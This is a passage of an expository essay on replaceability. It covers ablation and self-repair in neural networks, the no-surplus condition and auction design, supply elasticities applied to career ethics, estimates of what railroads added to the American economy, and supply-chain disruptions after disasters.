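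These newer studies also make it unlikely that rescaling is the main explanation. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, and the method identified them more accurately. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with unrelated disturbances of the same size, and found that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed. These results do not rule out Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate for ordinary text, because the tasks and measures differ.

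### Choosing what to put in its place

An ablated component still outputs a value, even if it is zero, and later components respond to that value. Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value misleads later components, just as a thermostat sending scrambled signals might overheat a room instead of merely failing to warm it.

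Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. On GPT-2 small's name task, the damage for the median component was 11% of that from zero ablation, 18% of that from using values from random inputs, and 33% of that from using the average value. By the reasoning behind the method, spoofing accounted for almost nine-tenths of that component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

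But the least damaging value may not be the best one for finding out what a component does on its own. If only some values activate a backup, optimal ablation will tend to choose one of them. Zebrafish geneticists face a similar problem when only some ways of disabling a gene activate related genes.

Ahmad and colleagues add that the usual replacement values weaken a signal by different amounts on different prompts. An average value may be neutral over a set of prompts but push the model strongly towards the wrong answer on one of them. Some of the variation in measured self-repair may therefore come from the ablation itself.

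### Looking for correction inside a network

Ablation can help identify which part of a network produces a behaviour, but it does not test whether that part, or the whole network, is an optimizer. A name mover can be essential to the right answer without optimizing for it, just as Filan's liver is essential to his income without optimizing for it. To look for control, we would need to disturb some quantity and see whether the network opposes the change.

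In a similar experiment on single heads, Rushing and Nanda multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the head's own input. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, as a heater on a thermostat does when something else has already warmed the room, but other heads contributed more.

They take the first response as evidence for the iterative inference hypothesis, on which the running total is a guess at the next word and many components adjust it to reduce its error. That would be a kind of correction, but its target would be a word prediction inside a single run, not an outcome in the world. The hypothesis also has trouble explaining why the rest of the network does not seem to make up for the loss of heads that do basic jobs, such as looking up the previous word.

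## Replaceable firms in theory and in economic estimates

Suppose a buyer values a part at 100 and two firms can make it, one at a cost of 60 and the other at 61. The cheaper firm gets the order, and it and the buyer together gain 40, the part's value minus its cost, which economists call the total surplus. If we remove the cheaper firm, the other makes the part and the surplus is 39. By the removal test, the cheaper firm contributed only 1, although it made the whole part. If we remove both firms, nobody makes the part and the surplus falls from 40 to zero.

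A participant's contribution is the surplus that disappears when we remove that participant. The firm's contribution therefore depends on its rival's cost, much as the Go player's score depended on who his backup was. In the table, the first firm always makes the part for 60.

| Rival's cost | First firm's contribution | Buyer's contribution | Sum of contributions | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
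| No rival | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 61 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The rival contributes nothing in any row, because the first firm can always fill the order without it. The contributions add up to the surplus only in the last row. The price there must be 60, so the buyer gets 40, the firms get nothing, and everyone receives exactly what their presence adds. This is called the no-surplus condition because nobody's trading partners get any surplus from dealing with that person in particular. Ostroy (1978) used it to characterise perfect competition in *The No-Surplus Condition as a Characterization of Perfectly Competitive Equilibrium*.

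When the rival's cost is 61, the condition narrowly fails. Any price from 60 to 61 is possible, because the buyer and the cheaper firm are each necessary for the last 1 of surplus but cannot both have it. The Shapley value, whose shares always sum to the total surplus, would give 7 to the cheaper firm and 6.5 to its idle rival. With no rival, the buyer and the firm bargain over the whole 40.

Adding a firm and removing one can have different effects on the surplus. When the costs are 60 and 61, adding another firm with a cost of 60 would leave the surplus unchanged, but removing the existing one would reduce it by 1. When both costs are 60, neither change makes any difference. In *Perfect competition in the continuous assignment model*, Gretsky, Ostroy and Zame (1999) mainly ask whether total gains change smoothly in this way as the population of traders changes. They show that seven conditions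 are equivalent to perfect competition, which they define as nobody being able to move prices in their own favour.

### Firms that earn what they add

*General Equilibrium and Market Socialism* (Makowski and Ostroy, 1992) explains why a firm's profit equals its counterfactual impact under perfect competition. Each of the firm's customers has a perfect substitute for dealing with it, so they would be no worse off without it. The firm must therefore already be keeping everything its presence adds as profit.

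A firm that makes zero profit has zero impact, because its output is worth exactly what its workers and materials could have produced elsewhere. Such a firm can still be as good at making the part as any in the world and produce thousands a day.

However, unless a firm faces real competition, zero profit does not show that it is replaceable. Makowski and Ostroy imagine a firm that sells at cost even though no other firm could ever make its product. It makes no profit, yet its customers would lose a great deal without it. They use Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, to illustrate how large such a loss might be.

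A market price also measures the loss from removing only the last unit, and losing a whole supplier can do much more harm per unit. Suppose a worker's first, second and third days each week add 50, 40 and 30 to a firm's output. If the daily wage equals what the last day adds, the worker earns 90 a week, but the firm would lose 120 in output if the worker left. This gap disappears under perfect competition because each worker supplies only a tiny part of the labour in the market.

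Some auctions apply the removal test directly. Suppose the two firms state their costs, the cheaper one wins, and the buyer pays it the *other* firm's figure. The winner receives 61 and earns 1, exactly its contribution. It has no reason to lie, because its own figure affects whether it wins but not what it receives. But if the buyer is also to gain its full contribution of 40, it must pay only 60, and the organiser has to supply the missing 1. *When Walras meets Vickrey*, by Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, proves a general version of this for markets where nobody buys or sells more than one item. Each seller receives the highest price at which the market would balance and each buyer pays the lowest, so the organiser has to cover the difference.

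A firm that wants higher profits therefore has a reason to become harder to replace. In *Value-Based Business Strategy*, Brandenburger and Stuart call a firm's contribution its added value and show that, under certain conditions, the firm cannot capture more than this. A firm must differ from its rivals to have any added value. In the example, the cheaper firm could raise its contribution from 1 to 11 by cutting its cost to 50. Its contribution would also be 11 if the rival's cost rose to 71, even if the firm itself did not improve.

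The market containing both firms ensures that the buyer can get a part for less than 70. Neither firm ensures this by itself, since the buyer can still get one if we remove either. This resembles Flint's view that the whole room is the optimizing system, and there is more reason to accept that view here, because no firm needs to monitor the total supply. Makowski and Ostroy quote an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek in which one of the world's sources of tin is lost. The price of tin rises, so users economise and other mines produce more, and most of the people involved never need to know what happened.

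Unlike a good thermostat, though, this market only partly restores the original quantity. The other mines produce more only because the price is higher, and at that price people use less tin.

### When a seller withdraws one unit

How much of a loss other sellers replace depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase their output. (Economists usually give the first a minus sign, which we can ignore.)

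Suppose buyers and sellers trade 1,000 units a month, the elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is 4. One seller withdraws one unit, or 0.1% of the total. The price rises until lower demand and higher supply together close this gap. For each 1% rise in price, they close a gap of 1% + 4% = 5%, so a rise of 0.02% is enough. Buyers then take 0.2 units fewer and the other sellers supply 0.8 units more. In general, the fall in total output for each unit withdrawn is

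elasticity of demand / (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply),

which in this case is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

When a seller withdraws one unit of output, total output stays the same if other sellers can expand without any rise in their costs (an infinite elasticity of supply), and falls by the whole unit if they cannot expand at all. Most markets lie in between, so a seller's impact is usually smaller than its output but larger than zero.

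When goods come in whole units, a loss of 0.2 is an average across many withdrawals. A factory might respond to higher prices only by adding a whole extra shift, so most single withdrawals would change nothing and an occasional one would change a lot. Someone who observed only a few withdrawals could easily conclude that they had no effect.

Both elasticities usually increase with time, as buyers find alternatives and sellers build new plants. The figures below are made up.

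| Time since the withdrawal | Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of supply | Share of withdrawn output still missing | Price rise if 1% of supply is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| A year | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 0.67% |
| A decade | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.1% |

The formula is accurate only for small changes. If half the sellers withdraw, the rest may reach full capacity, and then we can't predict the result by scaling up the effect of one withdrawal.

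In 2022 Germany lost a supplier far too large for the formula to apply. Russia had provided more than half of Germany's natural gas but cut off deliveries that summer, and some people predicted economic collapse. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, found that Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries and reduced its consumption by about 20%, so both responses in the formula occurred. But the study cannot show how the market would have responded without government help, since the government was also paying for import terminals and asking people to save gas.

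### "Someone else would do it"

People often defend taking a harmful job by saying that if they refused, someone else would do it. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. By the removal test, George's taking the job would slow the weapons' development.

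In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill uses the same reasoning to compare careers. Someone who takes a job at a charity may add only the difference between their own work and the next candidate's. Someone who takes a well-paid but morally controversial job may do little extra harm, because someone else would have taken it anyway, and can give away money that the other person would probably have kept. MacAskill concludes that the second career is often better.

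The elasticity formula is a problem for both the defence and the comparison. If a qualified person refuses a job, employers have to offer slightly more to attract someone else, and at the higher wage they create slightly fewer jobs. If the elasticity of supply is 4 and the elasticity of demand is 1, each refusal removes a fifth of a job on average. If the work needs rare skills, and the elasticities are only 0.25 for supply and 0.5 for demand, each refusal removes two-thirds of a job. "Someone else would do it" is strictly true only if the supply of equally good candidates is unlimited at the current wage. It is probably much closer to true for a trainee in a large bank than for one of a dozen people who understand a particular nerve agent.

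Replacing someone also takes the replacement away from other work. Suppose you would do work worth 100 at a charity and the runner-up would do work worth 90. If you take the job, the runner-up does work worth 70 elsewhere, for a total of 170. If you don't, the runner-up takes it and you do work worth at most 60 elsewhere, for a total of 150. Your impact is therefore 20, rather than the 10 you get by comparing only the work at the charity. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had earlier relied on the replaceability argument, wrote in 2015 that it had given the idea too much weight, partly because it had neglected such effects.

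If every chemist who could do George's job refused it, the laboratory would have to close, but one chemist's refusal would change nothing as long as the others were willing. Considering the removal of only one chemist therefore misses the power they have together. Parfit's argument that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set of acts applies to the chemists as well as to his two shooters.

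Williams thinks it matters that George would be acting against his deepest commitments, even if the outcome would be better with George in the laboratory, so his objection does not depend on how replaceable George is. A utilitarian can reply that George's discomfort is small compared with the harm the other chemist will do. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it can help us judge whether the case is realistic. George is certain that a replacement will be found and will do more harm, while people deciding about real jobs can rarely be sure of either.

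### America without railroads

Losing a whole technology is a kind of joint removal, because all the firms that use it disappear together. By 1890, for example, several railroad companies were competing to carry freight between Chicago and New York. Shippers could have managed fairly well if they had lost any one of these companies, but this doesn't show how they would have managed with no railroads.

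In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel compared the cost of shipping farm products on American railroads in 1890 with the cost of moving the same goods between the same places by the best alternative, mainly boats and horse-drawn wagons. The extra cost without railroads, called the social saving, was about 2.7% of gross national product (GNP), the economy's total yearly income. Fogel concluded that railroads had been useful but not indispensable.

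He regarded the social saving as an upper bound, because people would have shipped less without railroads. Suppose a railroad carries 100 crates for $1 each and a boat would charge $3. The social saving is $200. But if shippers would send only 40 crates at $3, they lose $2 on each of those, or $80. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, they also lose an average of $1 on each of the 60 crates they don't send, or $60. The total loss is $140.

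Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, used farmland prices to estimate how much the railroads mattered. They built a database of railroads and waterways and calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They then calculated each county's market access, which is roughly the total size of the markets it could reach, with less weight on those that were distant and expensive to reach. As the railroads spread between 1870 and 1890, land values rose by about 1.1% for every 1% increase in a county's market access. Donaldson and Hornbeck then removed all the railroads from the 1890 network, recalculated market access, and estimated that American farmland would have been worth 64% less. Their 2016 published version put the figure at 60%.

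They also tested possible backups. Canals and country roads already existed, but even expanding or improving them would have replaced only a small part of what the railroads did for farmers. In the earlier version, feasible new canals would have offset only 13% of the loss, and better country roads 20%. Land values would still have been about 56% lower with the canals and 51% lower with the roads.

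The estimated losses of 60% and 2.7% differ mostly because the first is a share of the value of farmland and the second a share of national income. Land that loses 60% of its value also loses about 60% of the yearly income it can earn, but farmland earned only a small part of the nation's income. Donaldson and Hornbeck put the yearly loss at about 3.2% of GNP, so two quite different methods give similar answers about farming.

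In later work on manufacturing, *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg used census data on industries in each county and found much larger national gains from the railroads than earlier studies had. They have since estimated that national productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railroads.

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their assumptions about the rest of the economy. If markets work perfectly, the last crate a factory makes is worth what it costs to make, so society loses nothing when the factory makes one crate fewer and its workers move elsewhere. But many nineteenth-century factories did not make extra goods that would have been worth more than the labour and materials needed, for example because they could not borrow enough to expand. Railroads increased economic activity in counties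 where this gap between value and cost was large.

Suppose each crate in the example is worth $5 more than what the resources used to make it could produce elsewhere. Losing the 60 crates that nobody ships without the railroad then costs society another $300. The total loss is $440, more than twice the social saving of $200. Fogel's figure is therefore an upper bound only if prices elsewhere in the economy match costs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg note that others, including the economic historian Paul David, had already disagreed with Fogel's conclusion.

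Fogel's method is the easiest of the three to check because it relies mainly on freight rates and quantities, but it misses any benefit that doesn't show up in the cost of freight. The land-value method captures benefits that farmers might not have been able to list, provided that land buyers were willing to pay for them. But it relies on differences between counties, and a railroad could make one county richer partly at the expense of another, such as a river port that previously had no competition for nearby customers. Turning those differences into a national loss requires a model of the whole country. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's larger figure also depends on how far the value of extra production exceeded its cost, which is much harder to measure than a freight rate.

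All three estimates also compare the real 1890 with an imagined one that has no railroads but otherwise has much the same technology. If Americans had gone without railroads for decades, engineers might have worked harder on other vehicles. Fogel thought motor vehicles might have arrived earlier. Such a backup is like the town's second baker, who opened a shop only because the first had closed, and we can't tell from 1890 freight rates or land prices how good it would have been.

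### Suppliers lost overnight

The two firms with costs of 60 and 61 are nearly perfect substitutes only before the buyer has chosen one. Suppose making the part also requires a mould that costs 15 and fits no other product. Before anyone has made the mould, the full costs are 75 and 76, and removing the cheaper firm costs 1. Once that firm has made its mould, it can supply another part for 60, while the rival would need 76. If a fire then destroys the firm and its mould, the loss is 16.

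Makowski and Ostroy (2013), in *Competitive Appropriation with Special Reference to Know-how*, describe how such fixed costs make it cheapest to stay with a current partner. Their examples are a printer who has already set the type for someone's business cards and a worker who has trained for one firm. In the mould example, the incumbent's advantage lasts until the mould wears out. The buyer then needs a new mould from either firm, so the cost of losing the incumbent falls back to 1. A firm that is hard to replace within a week can therefore be easy to replace over a decade.

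Natural disasters let economists observe what happens when a firm suddenly loses a supplier. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) used the accounts of listed American companies, which have to disclose their most important customers. They identified suppliers in counties hit by major disasters, such as hurricanes and floods, and compared the sales of these suppliers' customers with the sales of other firms. They took account of the customers' own locations to avoid counting direct damage from the same disaster.

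Customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points after a disaster hit one of their suppliers. For each dollar of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost about $2.40. If the customers could have found replacements at once, they should have lost almost nothing. The losses were concentrated among customers whose supplier made specialised goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents, as we would expect if such suppliers are the hardest to replace.

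The same customers' *other* suppliers lost sales too, because a customer that lacked one part made fewer finished products and so bought less of everything else. If these suppliers had been replacing the damaged one, they should have sold more. The suppliers were like A's sensor and heater, which are useless without each other, rather than like A and B.

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) studied the March 2011 earthquake in Japan, which caused the tsunami at Fukushima. It used records of who bought from whom among a very large number of Japanese firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output, but firms elsewhere that had suppliers there saw their sales growth fall by three to four percentage points compared with similar firms. Sales growth fell by about three points at firms that had customers there, which shows that buyers can also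 be hard to replace. Indirect partners, such as the customers of customers, were affected too. Using a model of the whole network, the researchers estimated that the disaster reduced the growth of Japan's national output by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

The model is needed because comparing affected and unaffected firms cannot give a national total. If competitors take over an affected firm's orders, the gap between them includes both the firm's loss and the competitors' gain, even though the country may have lost little. If the disaster also harms the comparison firms through longer chains of suppliers, the gap is too small.

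Some of the hardest inputs to replace after the earthquake were small parts of the final product. A plant near Fukushima was the only one in the world that made Xirallic, a glittering pigment for car paint, and several carmakers had to limit orders for certain colours until it reopened. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) found a similar dependence among the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. In the months after the earthquake, the subsidiaries' output fell roughly in proportion to their imports from Japan, so they found almost no substitutes for the missing parts.

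These studies cover months or a year or two, and the firms expected most of the damaged suppliers to recover. A customer that expects its old supplier back by summer has little reason to pay for a new mould. The losses therefore show how hard it was to do without the supplier temporarily, and losses after a permanent closure could be very different. Losses can also vary over the course of a short disruption. A customer with a month's stock loses nothing in the first week, whether or not another firm could make the part.

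After a fire in February 1997, other companies replaced a supplier's output much faster than these studies would suggest. The fire destroyed a factory of Aisin Seiki, which made nearly all of Toyota's brake-fluid proportioning valves, a small part that every car needed. Toyota kept very little stock, and most of its assembly lines in Japan stopped within days. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1998) describes how dozens of other companies, including a sewing machine manufacturer, began to make the valves with almost no experience of them. Toyota's production was close to normal a little over a week after the fire.

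Toyota's output in the first few days suggests that Aisin's factory was indispensable, but Toyota's output two weeks later suggests that it made almost no difference. The later measurement leaves out the burden of replacing the factory, because the other companies had put aside their own work and used general-purpose machines that were slower than Aisin's. They also had Aisin's drawings and help from its engineers, which they would not have had if the whole firm had disappeared along with the factory.
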